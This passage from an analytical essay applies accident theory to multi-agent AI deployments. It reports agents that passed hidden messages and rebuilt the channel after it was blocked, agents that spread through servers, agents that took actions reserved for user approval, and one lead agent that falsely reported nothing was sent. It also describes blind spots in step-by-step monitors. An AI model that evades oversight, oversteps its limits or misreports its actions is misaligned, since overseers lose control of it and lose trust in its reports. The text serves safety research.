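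*The CASE Framework* (2026) gives three reasons why groups of agents are hard to predict: tests of one agent reveal little about a population, agents built on the same model tend to fail together, and shared memory and tools feed each agent's output back to the others. The paper cites experiments in which 24 to 200 agents, playing repeated coordination games, developed collective biases that no individual agent had. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of markets in which agents divided the goods among themselves. The agents had no instructions to collude, and each faithfully pursued its own goal.

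*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes that checking every component cannot replace checking the whole system. It relies partly on a taxonomy, built from 1,642 records of agents at work, that sorts failures into flawed system design, misalignment between agents and poor verification of results.

Much of this literature sorts risks into categories. *EAIR* (2026), a taxonomy for companies that use several agents together, acknowledges that organization theory, including Perrow's, anticipated several of its categories. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask that accounts of AI catastrophe argue separately for each step from the first failure to the final harm. An account that calls an agent incident a normal accident should do the same, because the label explains little by itself.

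### Which features fit and which are choices

| Feature of a deployment | Effect | Can the deployer undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Services that several agents share | More complex interactions | Mostly, by separating them |
| Shared credentials | More complex interactions | Yes, and cheaply |
| Opaque reasoning | More complex interactions | Only in part |
| Speed | Tighter coupling | Usually, by adding delays |
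| Replacements that run the same model | Less slack than there seems to be | In part, by using different models |
| No easy way to pause | Tighter coupling | Usually in tests, less easily in live services |

Shared services and credentials are what Perrow calls common-mode connections, where one part serves several others. The amount field in the invoice example was one, and so was the package service through which OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents left each other messages. Deployers can remove such connections, but they may gain less from doing so than a plant engineer would. In one of Perrow's cases, a tanker on the Mississippi scraped a sunken wreck, and oil seeped through the pump room into the engine room, where it exploded. Unlike the oil, agents with a hard task may well look for a way in. After OpenAI withdrew the shared credential, its agents built a new message board by another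 method.

Because agents' reasoning is opaque, the people who run them must infer it from logs, alerts and whatever the agents write about it, much as the reactor operators judged the water in the core from the level in another tank. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that when several agents share a task, there may be no single complete record of what happened. An organization could remove some of its ignorance by reading the agents' written reasoning, but the rest is harder to remove. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) argues that agents pursue goals in ways a human colleague would not, and that more capable models will probably be harder to predict.

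The comparison with a reactor is misleading on speed. All four failures at Three Mile Island occurred within 13 seconds, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face took hours to spread through its servers. That was still too fast for the people responsible, who did not know it was happening. But Perrow's test for tight coupling is whether a process can wait, and most agent work, such as processing an invoice, can. Some tasks cannot, like defending a network under attack, where delay itself does harm. Agents get ahead of their reviewers largely because organizations give them standing permissions and few points at which they must stop. Organizations do this for efficiency, the same reason industry builds tightly coupled plants.

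A deployer can replace a faulty agent in seconds, much as a university can find another teacher, but a replacement that runs the same model probably has the same fault. Loose coupling can also work against the deployer, because the alternative routes that help operators recover when a part fails also help an agent get around a blocked route.

The biggest difference between agents and a nuclear plant is that agents are easier to pause. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so operators have to keep cooling it. An agent evaluation does nothing more once its processes stop, although stopping them doesn't undo a password theft or a payment. Live services are harder to halt because customers depend on them, and may become even harder to halt once the staff who used to do the work by hand have left.

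Agent deployments therefore resemble Perrow's complex systems fairly closely, but their tight coupling is mostly a choice, so deployers can loosen it. A company that removed the pauses from a process can't blame the nature of the technology when nobody has time to step in.

### Objections to the theory

A rival school, high-reliability theory, holds that some organizations run hazardous technology with very few accidents. Its researchers studied US aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others, and attributed their safety to training, learning from near misses, plentiful backups and a shared commitment to safety. They also reported that authority could move between the top and the front line as the situation required, which would solve Perrow's management problem.

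Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) reply in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the high-reliability organizations were safe because their systems were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits the handoffs between them and keeps aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. The high-reliability researchers themselves described people with nearly complete technical knowledge of their work, which nobody who runs AI agents could claim to have.

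The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools using accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defense system, and found high-reliability theory inadequate. He also found that groups within these organizations protected their own interests, which made training ineffective and meant that lessons from accidents often went unlearned. Perrow had underplayed this point. This summary of Sagan comes from Perrow, who was not a neutral party. The comparison is evidence against relying on high-reliability practices, such as studying near misses, to make a complex, tightly coupled system safe, but it offers little evidence against the practices themselves.

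The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that Perrow's theory is vague and covers few accidents. Perrow concedes much of the second point. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow writes that Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had all made large mistakes. Perrow answers the charge of vagueness by citing a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry and supported the theory. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) proposes indicators of when individually reliable agents become unstable as a group. These would help, but investigators still have no accepted scale for rating a deployment.

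Perrow's theory is narrow, which matters when others use its name. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applied Perrow's label to the July breach within weeks of its disclosure. In Perrow's purest case, there is no pressure to produce and "no one did anything seriously wrong". The breach probably doesn't fit that case, because there was advice to let the June run continue and executives put the release schedule first. *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) more loosely compares the breach to an industrial accident that spreads into the neighborhood, a comparison that holds whether or not anyone erred.

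In 1981 Perrow expected owners to avoid the label, since using it would mean admitting that the system would fail again. He thought they would rather call an accident a freak event, or blame a part or a person they could replace. A company that now accepts the label to clear its staff should also accept the rest of the argument, that the system needs redesigning.

Dulac and colleagues accept Perrow's two dimensions but think his conclusion is too pessimistic. They argue that he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which does add complexity. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, decouple its parts or add interlocks, which block an action until conditions are safe. They do not have to foresee every accident, because a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting every way it might sink. By 2001 Perrow, too, was recommending decoupling and smaller operations.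 The remaining disagreement is largely about whether organizations will pay for simpler designs.

Their other correction, which matters more for agents, is that parts can interact dangerously even when none has failed, whereas Perrow wrote about failures that interact. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, also stresses that accidents can happen while every component meets its specification. In the invoice workflow, for example, both components did what their teams had built them to do, so an investigator looking for Perrow's small failures would find none.

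*Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of military software accidents, objects that both schools look only at what happens after a system enters service. In one of its examples, a Patriot missile battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The battery's software lost precision if it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew this and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect operators to run the system that long. The study concludes that the accident "was not 'normal'", since people understood the cause and had a fix. It blames the distance between the Army's users and the contractor's programmers, and finds similar problems in three other accidents or groups of accidents.

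Perrow counts design among the things that can fail, so the study overstates the contrast a little. But it is right that calling an accident inevitable can hide a decision somebody made years earlier. With AI agents, less time passes between the decision and the accident, but the decision can still be hidden. Before the July tests began, OpenAI's training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing outside systems, and a company that buys a model from another developer may know nothing about how its training went.

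### Whether safeguards add to the danger

Perrow argues that adding safeguards can create new kinds of accident. The misleading light at Three Mile Island was a safety improvement. In 1966 the Fermi reactor in Michigan partly melted after a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant. After Three Mile Island, reactor operators were newly instructed to keep the emergency water running. Within months, following those instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the next version of the instructions moved back toward the old advice. OpenAI's package service is another example, because it was meant to let the agents work without an internet connection.

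The accidents that safeguards prevent leave less of a trace, so these cases don't show that safeguards in general do more harm than good. But they are a reason to ask what a particular safeguard can do. Separate credentials remove a connection. A monitor that only reads an agent's reasoning adds little besides alerts, though alerts take up operators' attention. At Three Mile Island, so many alarms sounded that the operators had to turn some off.

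Safeguards that act on the system carry more risk. Hochstein considers a proposal to make AI agents the first responders when software breaks, with a person called only when the agents are stuck. The agents would need permission to change live systems. Hochstein expects them to fix many faults, but they might make a fault they can't fix worse before anyone joins in. The people who arrive would then face the original problem, the agents' attempted repairs and perhaps agents that are still trying to fix it. DomainTools' *Cybersecurity Reading List* (2026) raises a similar concern about the centers where security staff watch for attacks. These centers already miss alerts and are now adding agents to a tightly coupled system.

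These problems may stay hidden for a long time. Allspaw (2026), in *Common reverberations of introducing AI*, describes a pattern that the safety researchers David Woods and Sidney Dekker identified in other industries. A new tool raises expectations, and staff invent workarounds for the complications it brings. The workarounds hide these complications from outsiders. When a situation arises that the workarounds can't handle, outsiders attribute the failure to human error.

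A stop control also acts on the system, but its effect is simple and people can rehearse it. It works best where the task can halt safely at any point. An agent stopped halfway through moving customer records between two databases may leave both of them wrong, so its designers have to decide beforehand where it can safely stop.

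## Why approving each action does not approve the outcome

Organizations rarely rely on a stop control alone. They also have a person, a fixed rule or another AI model check each action an agent proposes before it goes ahead. If every action passes, they usually treat the whole run as approved. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey and colleagues explain formally why approving every action does not amount to approving the run.

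### Local and overall authorization

A trace is the sequence of actions an agent takes in one run, written *t* = *a*₁*a*₂…*a*ₙ. Each action has a guard, a condition that the system's current state must meet before the action may proceed. A trace is locally authorized if every guard holds when its action comes up. A separate global policy, Φ, defines what the user authorized for the whole run. A locally authorized trace that violates Φ demonstrates a "compositional authorization failure".

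The invoice workflow provides such a witness. Let *T* be the invoice's original total and *x* the amount field that the router reads, both starting at $11,000. Φ requires a director's approval before payment whenever *T* is above $10,000.

| Action | Guard | *x* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *a*₁: subtract tax | The tax figure is correct | $10,300 |
| *a*₂: subtract discount | The supplier agreed to the discount | $9,900 |
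| *a*₃: send to the manager | *x* is no more than $10,000 | $9,900 |
| *a*₄: manager approves | The goods arrived and the price matches the order | $9,900 |
| *a*₅: pay | The approver chosen by the router has approved | $9,900 |

All five guards hold, but *T* is above $10,000 and no director has approved, so the trace violates Φ. None of the guards mentions *T*. If the guard on payment also compared *T* with the limit, it would stop this payment, and the monitor would only have to store one number from the start of the run.

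A monitor that follows a single run can catch many of these failures if it keeps the right information. Pandey and colleagues tested this with an agent running the model Qwen3-30B on a calendar task, in which the user had consented to a limited total amount of disclosure. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although each disclosure was permissible by itself. With a guard that compared each action with the agent's declared purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented all such failures and blocked none of the 120 harmless runs used as controls. Another model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the weakness is in the checks, but whether it leads to failures depends on the model.

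### Policies that no single run can break

Some policies are harder to enforce. Suppose a user asks a scheduling assistant to find a meeting time and lets it share which slots are free. The assistant can read the whole calendar, but its offers must not depend on why a slot is busy. In one run, the busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the same slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots were free in both runs, so either offer is fine by itself. A reviewer would have to compare the runs to see that the private reason may have influenced the choice.

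The policy here requires the agent to disclose the same thing in any two runs that have the same task and the same authorized information. A single run can't break this rule alone, because a violation is a difference between two runs. A monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag anything under this policy, however intelligent it is.

Pandey and colleagues illustrated this by having nine AI models judge the scheduling runs step by step. Eight approved every step in all 30 trials. The ninth blocked a step in three trials, but it also blocked one in a harmless control. All nine blocked an openly forbidden action every time, so they were not simply lax. When the same models judged both runs together, eight flagged the problem in all 30 trials and the other flagged it in 17.

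An organization can respond by accepting false alarms or by comparing runs, either as the agent works or in a later audit. It can also prevent the problem by giving the part of the system that writes the offer only the free and busy times. This takes an extra execution, and the assistant can no longer use the rest of the calendar for legitimate purposes.

Two runs can differ simply because the agent chooses at random among free slots, so a difference does not prove a leak. Auditors of such an agent need many runs and can only reach a statistical conclusion. There is little evidence so far that agents commonly leak in this way, and an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 over 80 scheduling episodes found no leak. But there is still a limit to what an incident review can establish from the log of one run, even a complete one.

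### Authority creep

In the invoice workflow, two approved changes to a number also changed who was entitled to approve the payment. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) call this authority creep in *Compositional Policy Violations*. Without any component asserting authority over the decision, the components change a number that a routing rule uses, and the rule then sends the decision to someone other than the person meant to make it under the policy.

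The main example is an insurer that must escalate any application with three or more material exceptions to its guidelines. An extraction step flags four: an expired certificate, confusion over two addresses, an unclassified earlier loss and a discrepancy in floor area. The next step finds that both addresses belong to one property, which leaves three exceptions. Another step matches the loss to a claim already on file and removes it as a duplicate, which leaves two. A later step classifies the floor-area discrepancy as immaterial. The count is now one, so the router does not escalate the application.

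A monitor attached to one step has only that step's data and rule. At the router, for example, it can confirm that one is less than three. The violation lies in how the router's number relates to the original evidence, and no single step has both. Kurady and colleagues stress that such a monitor has no signal at all, rather than a weak one, so making it more accurate would not help.

For a related reason, investigators cannot identify a culprit by finding the step that crossed the limit. The order of the steps determines which one crosses it. Removing any one exception would leave three, which still requires escalation. The step that takes the count from three to two appears responsible only because another step ran before it. Similarly, the discount took the invoice below $10,000 because the tax component had already run. In the opposite order, the tax component would have done so.

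It is not clear that anything went wrong in the insurance example. Kurady and colleagues reserve the term for judgment calls and exclude corrections of plain errors, which have one right answer. Merging two records of one property and deleting a duplicate loss both look like corrections. If they were, the application never had more than two real exceptions, and the router was right not to escalate. The answer depends on whether the policy counts all the exceptions first flagged or only those that remain after checking.

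The paper describes three other ways in which correct steps can break a policy:

- **Threshold laundering:** A check comes too early. The insurer compares $210,000 of past losses with a $250,000 limit, a later document adds $75,000, and nobody checks again.
- **Cumulative sum violation:** Nobody checks the total. A purchasing agent makes three purchases of $90, each under its $100 limit, and exceeds a daily limit of $250.
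- **Context collapse:** Each summary is faithful to the one before it, but details disappear along the way. A loss "under investigation" becomes simply a loss, and the underwriter approves an application that the original documents would have sent for referral.

Each failure needs a different repair. For authority creep, the router has to recount from the original evidence. An early check has to run again on the final value, and a missing total needs a new check. After context collapse, someone has to go back to the original documents. The paper's worked examples use invented figures, and it reports no measurements, so it does not establish how often these failures happen in practice.

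### Authorization drift

A user's instructions can lose details in the same way as an insurance file. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often teams of agents overstep limits that the user stated at the start. At each handoff, a limit may be preserved, weakened or absent in what the next agent receives. Authorization drift has occurred if the limit is weakened or absent in what the acting agent receives. Treating a condition as already met counts as weakening it.

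The 600 test tasks were ordinary office work in eight fields, including finance, healthcare and law. They involved no attacker, planted instructions, malicious agents, false data or collusion between agents. In each task, the agents had to do some preparation and leave certain actions, about three on average, until the user approved them. In one, they had to check a batch of supplier payments and prepare it for approval without paying anyone. The agents also had the tools for the reserved actions, so they might finish the job without waiting for approval.

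The researchers compared nine arrangements. One was a single agent. Four were networks of peers that could pass work to each other: one with two peers, two with four, and one with eight. The other four were trees with one, two or three levels of supervisors delegating to workers. One of the four-peer networks and one of the trees gave agents specialized roles. Five sets of runs each used a single model throughout: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.7 Plus, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.6 Sol. A sixth used Sol for the lead agent and Nano for the delegated work. The table shows averages across the five single-model sets, without any added defense.

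| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks in which an agent took a reserved action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Peer networks (all four) | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

Adding a third level of supervisors raised the completion rate by half a percentage point and the rate of unauthorized actions by eight points. The number of agents does not explain the rise in unauthorized actions, because networks of eight peers had as many agents doing the tasks as the three-level trees but rarely took such actions.

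One healthcare run shows how an instruction can be lost when agents delegate work. The user wanted a child's immunization record prepared for a school, with nothing sent until a nurse had reviewed it. The lead agent passed this on correctly to two team supervisors. One supervisor forwarded an empty message to its workers, who inferred the goal and sent the record twice. The other team still had the instruction and stopped after drafting the record. The lead agent then wrongly reported that nothing had been sent.

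But lost instructions explain only some of the unauthorized actions. In three-level teams running Qwen3.7 Plus, agents took reserved actions in 33.5% of tasks, yet an AI judge reading the transcripts found a weakened or missing limit in only 1.3%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 23.0% and 1.0%. The judge missed about one in six such cases in a validation sample, far too few to explain the difference. It seems that in most of these runs the limit survived the handoffs and an agent broke it anyway.

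GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite pattern. Its teams lost the limit in 44.7% of multi-agent runs but took reserved actions in only 0.6%. In supervisor trees, the rate of reserved actions was 24.9% when Sol led cheaper Nano workers, 1.0% when Sol filled every role, and about 9% when Nano did. Drift is a good explanation here, since the lead often dropped the limit and the workers were less cautious than Sol would have been. Working alone, Sol had overstepped in 1.0% of tasks and Nano in 0.3%. A competent evaluator could have approved each model on those results without foreseeing how they would act together.

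The study does not isolate why deeper trees do worse. Three-level teams made roughly 50 to 90 tool calls per task, compared with five to seven for a single agent, so they had many more chances to overstep. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that depth, handoffs and tool calls rose together. The instructions also differed. The single agent was made responsible for staying within the user's request, whereas workers were told to finish their assignments end to end and use all relevant tools, though also to stay within the assignment. A deployer could change such instructions much more easily than the team's structure.

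### Showing the approver the consequence

A person who approves actions one at a time has much the same limited view as a step-by-step monitor. *Agent Approval Laundering* (2026) describes records that correctly name the command a person approved but omit some effects of the workflow that command started.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes showing the approver the combined consequence of the agent's actions instead. In its example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and to send the auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted. Unlike the MASDRIFT tests, this scenario has an attacker, whose instructions in a supplier's note caused the copying. But an approver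 would face the same difficulty if the agent had copied the rows by mistake.

The system keeps its own record of what the agent does and where each file's contents came from. A new file inherits the history of everything that went into it, even if the agent used only part of the material. Before a consequential action, a monitor works out the combined effect and compares it with the user's restriction. If the relevant history is incomplete, the monitor returns "unknown", so that missing evidence isn't treated as evidence of safety. Otherwise, it returns "violation" if the effect would break the restriction and "allowed" if it would not.

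The screen shows the approver the user's original restriction, the exact action and a sentence on the combined effect, for instance that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. It links that sentence to the events behind it but does not show the verdict.

Eighty volunteers tested four versions of the approval screen, 20 people to each, and half of the requests they judged were unsafe. They approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 43.3% when it included the exact details of the action, and 32.5% when it also included the original restriction and a full chronological log. With the new screen, which contained the same facts as the log, they approved 24.2%. After adjustment, the new screen led to 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more, so the new layout may have had no effect.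 The evidence is stronger that people decide better when they have the history.

But the new screen also slowed reviewers, whose median decision took 33.2 seconds, compared with 16.3 with the conventional prompt, and approvals of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the new screen and the same number with the log. Reviewers at work would also see unsafe requests far less often than in the study, where one in two was unsafe, and this could make them less watchful.

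The monitor did better without people, flagging 107 of 120 violations, missing seven and returning "unknown" for six. When the researchers let it block both violations and unknown cases, malicious runs with unauthorized effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. Without a record of earlier steps, the monitor caught only 16 of 80 violations that depended on the history, compared with 69 when it had the full record.

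### What the remedies cost and miss

Checking the whole sequence of actions covers most of the failures described so far, but only if the log contains what the policy refers to. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through a monitor with five general rules, including one that requires approval before any deletion. On one widely used set of recordings, the monitor flagged 70.1% of successful attacks. It also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs overall and 79.2% of those in banking tasks. Because the recordings contained no approvals, the monitor could only flag risky types of action. Many company logs may also lack approvals.

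More detailed records allow more precise rules, but an attacker may be able to write to those records. Kekatos and colleagues found that a single planted line defeated a simple check on where data came from in 94% to 99% of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. They fixed this by tying the check to the specific lookup that produced the data.

The response to a failed check also matters. *AgentLTL* (2026) tested seven models on rules about whole procedures. Blocking a wrong step and warning the agent improved compliance for five of them. Ending the run was the worst setting for four, because the agent had no chance to recover. Every model did worst at keeping the overall order of steps, which a check on one step cannot assess.

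Keeping original values is easy for the invoice but harder in other cases. Kurady and colleagues note that if a step deletes the evidence it discards, no later check can recover it. Re-deciding a case from the original documents can take nearly as much work as handling it without automation. And if the recount involves judgment, such as whether an exception is material, a checker that runs a similar AI model may repeat the original judgment.

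Later actions can also be checked against the user's original request. In one defense tested in MASDRIFT, a separate agent turned the request into a rule for each tool at the start, and a monitor checked every later action against those rules, regardless of what the agents had told each other. This reduced reserved actions in all six model configurations. In the mixed Sol and Nano teams, they fell from 12.5% to 2.0% of tasks. Overall, task completion fell by 1.6 percentage points, and the models processed 7% to 19% more text. The defense worked partly because 88% of the lost limits had disappeared at the first handoff, before most of the team had started work.

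**Allowing authority only to narrow** prevents any agent from giving another more permission than it has itself, but it can also block necessary work. In the other defense Xu and colleagues tested, agents passed the rules along with the task, and each handoff could tighten but never loosen them. This almost eliminated reserved actions, but also much of the useful work. In the worst configurations, the defense blocked 54.5% of the calls the task required and reduced completion by 36.3 points. Agents could not predict what later agents would need, so they tightened the rules too far, and later agents could not loosen them. The model that tightened the rules did not have the user's original request, so a better-informed version might do less damage.

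**Sending unknown cases to a person** avoids the choice between blocking useful work and letting everything through. Hossain and colleagues recommend it but tested only blocking. When their monitor's records were incomplete, blocking unknown cases reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%, compared with at least 83% when the records were complete. A person might have allowed some of the blocked tasks to go ahead.

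The protection this remedy gives depends on how people respond to the confirmation requests. In the MASDRIFT tests, the researchers approved every confirmation request automatically. When they replayed the runs and refused every one, the defense based on the original request left reserved actions in at most 0.1% of tasks. Task completion fell by about one point or less in five configurations and by 5.8 points in the sixth. A person could therefore have refused nearly all the unauthorized actions that remained under this defense with automatic approval.

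People do not always refuse excessive actions when asked to approve them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a scripted assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, and chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When asked about the excessive actions, they approved 133 of 199. They blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of these actions than people who had to decide on every action. They also saw fewer prompts than that group, so approval fatigue is not an obvious explanation.

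But going beyond the task is not always harmful. All 31 rule-writers who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment. The study is better evidence that people postpone decisions than that they make dangerous ones.

### Who writes the policy on the whole

All these remedies need a statement of what the whole run may do. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) distinguish the policy an organization wrote down from the one it actually requires. In one example, an airline tells its agent to offer $50 if a flight is delayed and the customer asks to change the flight. The airline meant to compensate every delayed customer, but an agent that follows the written rule, or a tool that enforces it, will turn away those who only report the delay.

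In tests, agents learned the intended policy from a developer's corrections and closed up to 82% of the performance gap between them and a system that a human had given the right policy. The method depends on a developer who recognizes a wrong result. The company in the invoice example had nobody to do this, because no one was watching who received invoices just over the limit.

Users could also write the rules, since they know what they want from a task and several coding products let them write rules in ordinary language. But *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found no user-written rules of this kind in any of the 13 research papers it reviewed on specifying policies, so there has been little research on how well they work. Users may also not know which components share a field or a credential. Only the deployer is likely to know that, so it is best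 placed to write rules about combinations.

A deployer can ask an AI model to write the rules, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that this is circular if the same model must obey them. Someone who manipulated the model's instructions could get it to grant itself more authority. The separate agent in the MASDRIFT defense avoided part of this problem and was good at telling required actions from reserved ones. But the user stated the limits in every task, so the tests provide little evidence about limits that users leave unstated. Even a stated limit can change when it is turned into a rule, and *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) notes that rules extracted from ordinary language are correct only if they keep the restriction the author intended.

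The Φ used for the invoice has the same problem. It refers to the original total, but the written policy didn't specify which amount counted. If the company meant the net amount, sending the invoice to the manager was correct and no check should have stopped it. Somebody in finance had to settle this before any software could enforce it. If nobody did, a reviewer should ask whether a competent finance chief would have noticed the ambiguity when the company automated the routing. If finance had chosen the original total and the company still let the router read the net amount, the reviewer can examine that decision, even though every later approval was reasonable.

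## How limits loosen and reviews weaken over time

A company can set sensible limits for an agent, enforce them from the first day, and still lose most of them within two years. A manager raises a threshold, a reviewer starts to skim, and a temporary permission stays because nobody remembers to remove it. Safety researchers call this drift. It makes it harder to judge whether anyone erred, because each step can look reasonable compared with the one before.

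Four especially influential accounts of drift come from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, the American sociologist Diane Vaughan, the US Army officer Scott Snook and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. The accounts differ on what drifts.

### A boundary that is hard to see

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second gives people more work than they will accept, and crossing the third makes the work unsafe. People have a good deal of freedom in how they do their jobs, and they keep trying small variations, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. But workers look for ways to save effort and managers press for lower costs, so over time the work moves away from the first two boundaries and toward the third. Safety campaigns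 push the other way, but only while they last.

The safety boundary is harder to see than financial loss or overwork, especially where several safeguards protect against the same accident. Someone who skips one safeguard sees no effect, because the others still work. How much one department can safely skip then depends on what other departments have already skipped, which it usually doesn't know. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passengers and schedule had each been saving money or time in their own area, and none of them could see the combined effect.

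Rasmussen adds that if an extra safety measure had prevented the final mistake, another cause would very likely have set off the accident later. That is plausible for a system with no safety margin left, but nobody can test it for a single accident.

### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, had argued against launching in freezing weather because the rubber seals in the boosters might fail, but managers overruled them.

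Vaughan studied how the decision came about and named the process "normalization of deviance". *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the findings. Engineers had seen eroded seals after earlier flights and had documented the damage openly, but each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. Meanwhile the schedule slipped. NASA had once required evidence that a launch was safe, but the engineers who objected that night had to show that it was unsafe.

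In Vaughan's account, people could see the evidence throughout, but their interpretation of it changed. She argues that the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe and did not knowingly risk lives to keep to a schedule. Perrow, however, classed Challenger among the accidents in which people had made large mistakes. Both can be right, because a sincere belief may be unreasonable. The engineers had described the danger, with reasons, to people who could have stopped the launch. Vaughan explains well why the warning failed to persuade those people, but her explanation does less to excuse them.

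### The Black Hawk shootdown

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The pilots mistook them for Iraqi Mi-24 helicopters, although the crew of an AWACS radar plane was directing the fighters, according to New World Encyclopedia's *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*. The day's flight orders gave no details of the helicopter flight, and the radar plane's controller did not pass any on. The National Interest's *Tragedy* concludes that the fighter pilots did not know friendly helicopters were in the area they had been sent to check.

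The Air Force blamed several factors after two of its F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in 1994. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, applies a model that looks for inadequate control at each level of an organization. Snook's *Friendly Fire* recounts that almost two years of inquiries with virtually unlimited resources identified no culprit, and nobody was convicted. *1994 — April 14, Two USAF F-15s Shoot down 2 USA Black Hawks*, a compilation of sources by US Deadly Events, lists a newspaper report that the Pentagon found human failure in 1994 and another that an Air Force officer was acquitted in 1995. The acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove a crime, so it leaves open whether somebody erred.

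Snook attributes the accident to "practical drift", the gradual departure of practice from written procedure, and concludes that the people involved behaved much as one would expect. A unit finds that a rule written for the whole operation does not suit its daily work, so it stops following the rule exactly. This does little harm while units work separately, but when they have to rely on each other, each may assume that the others still follow the written rule. The same could happen with an AI agent. A security team might grant it broad access because the rules say that product staff read every action, without knowing that the product staff have stopped doing so.

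### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

In January 2000 an Alaska Airlines jet crashed into the Pacific because the screw mechanism that tilted its horizontal tail had failed. Without regular grease, the thread that held the tail in place would wear away. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* traces how often the schedule called for greasing.

| Date | Flight hours between lubrications |
|---|---|
| Mid-1960s, manufacturer's advice | 300–350 |
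| 1985 | 700 |
| 1987 | 1,000 |
| 1991 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | 1,600 |
| 1996 | About 2,550 |

Some of these steps were side effects. Lubrication was part of a routine check, so when planners spaced out the check, the lubrication also became less frequent. In 1996 they scheduled it separately, every eight months with no limit on flight hours, which at this airline meant about every 2,550 hours. No single step did much more than double the interval, but together they made it seven or eight times as long. With the regulator's agreement, the airline also extended the interval between checks for thread wear from 2,500 flight hours to about 9,550. The manufacturer had recommended 3,600.

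Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, lists five features of such cases:

- **Scarcity and competition:** The organization has to save time and money to survive.
- **Small steps:** Each change departs only slightly from the last one.
- **Sensitive dependence on initial conditions:** Small differences at the start can have large effects later.
- **Unruly technology:** The equipment is less predictable and controllable than managers believe.
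- **Contribution of the protective structure:** The committees, regulators and reviews that should contain the risk help to produce it.

The process continues because a company can immediately measure what it saves by greasing a screw less often, but can't easily measure how much safety it has given up. Every uneventful flight then looks like proof that no safety was lost.

Dekker writes that nobody broke a rule in extending the wear checks. But the screw recovered from the wreck showed no sign of adequate lubrication at the last scheduled service, and it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without fresh grease. So although years of approved changes had used up the margin, someone also appears to have missed or botched a routine lubrication.

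### How the four accounts differ

| Account | What changes | The written rule at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | Everyday work, under pressure from cost and effort | Often still there, but people work around it |
| Vaughan | How people interpret warning signs | People still hold the required reviews |
| Snook | Each unit's local practice | Unchanged, but units have stopped following it |
| Dekker | The approved limit itself | Looser, and people comply with it |

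An auditor needs a different check to find each of these problems. Comparing practice with the current rule will reveal practical drift. Alaska's lubrication schedule would have passed that audit, because the schedule was the rule. To catch that kind of drift, an auditor has to compare the current rule with the original one. Neither comparison will reveal normalized warnings, so someone has to review old warnings and ask on what grounds people closed them.

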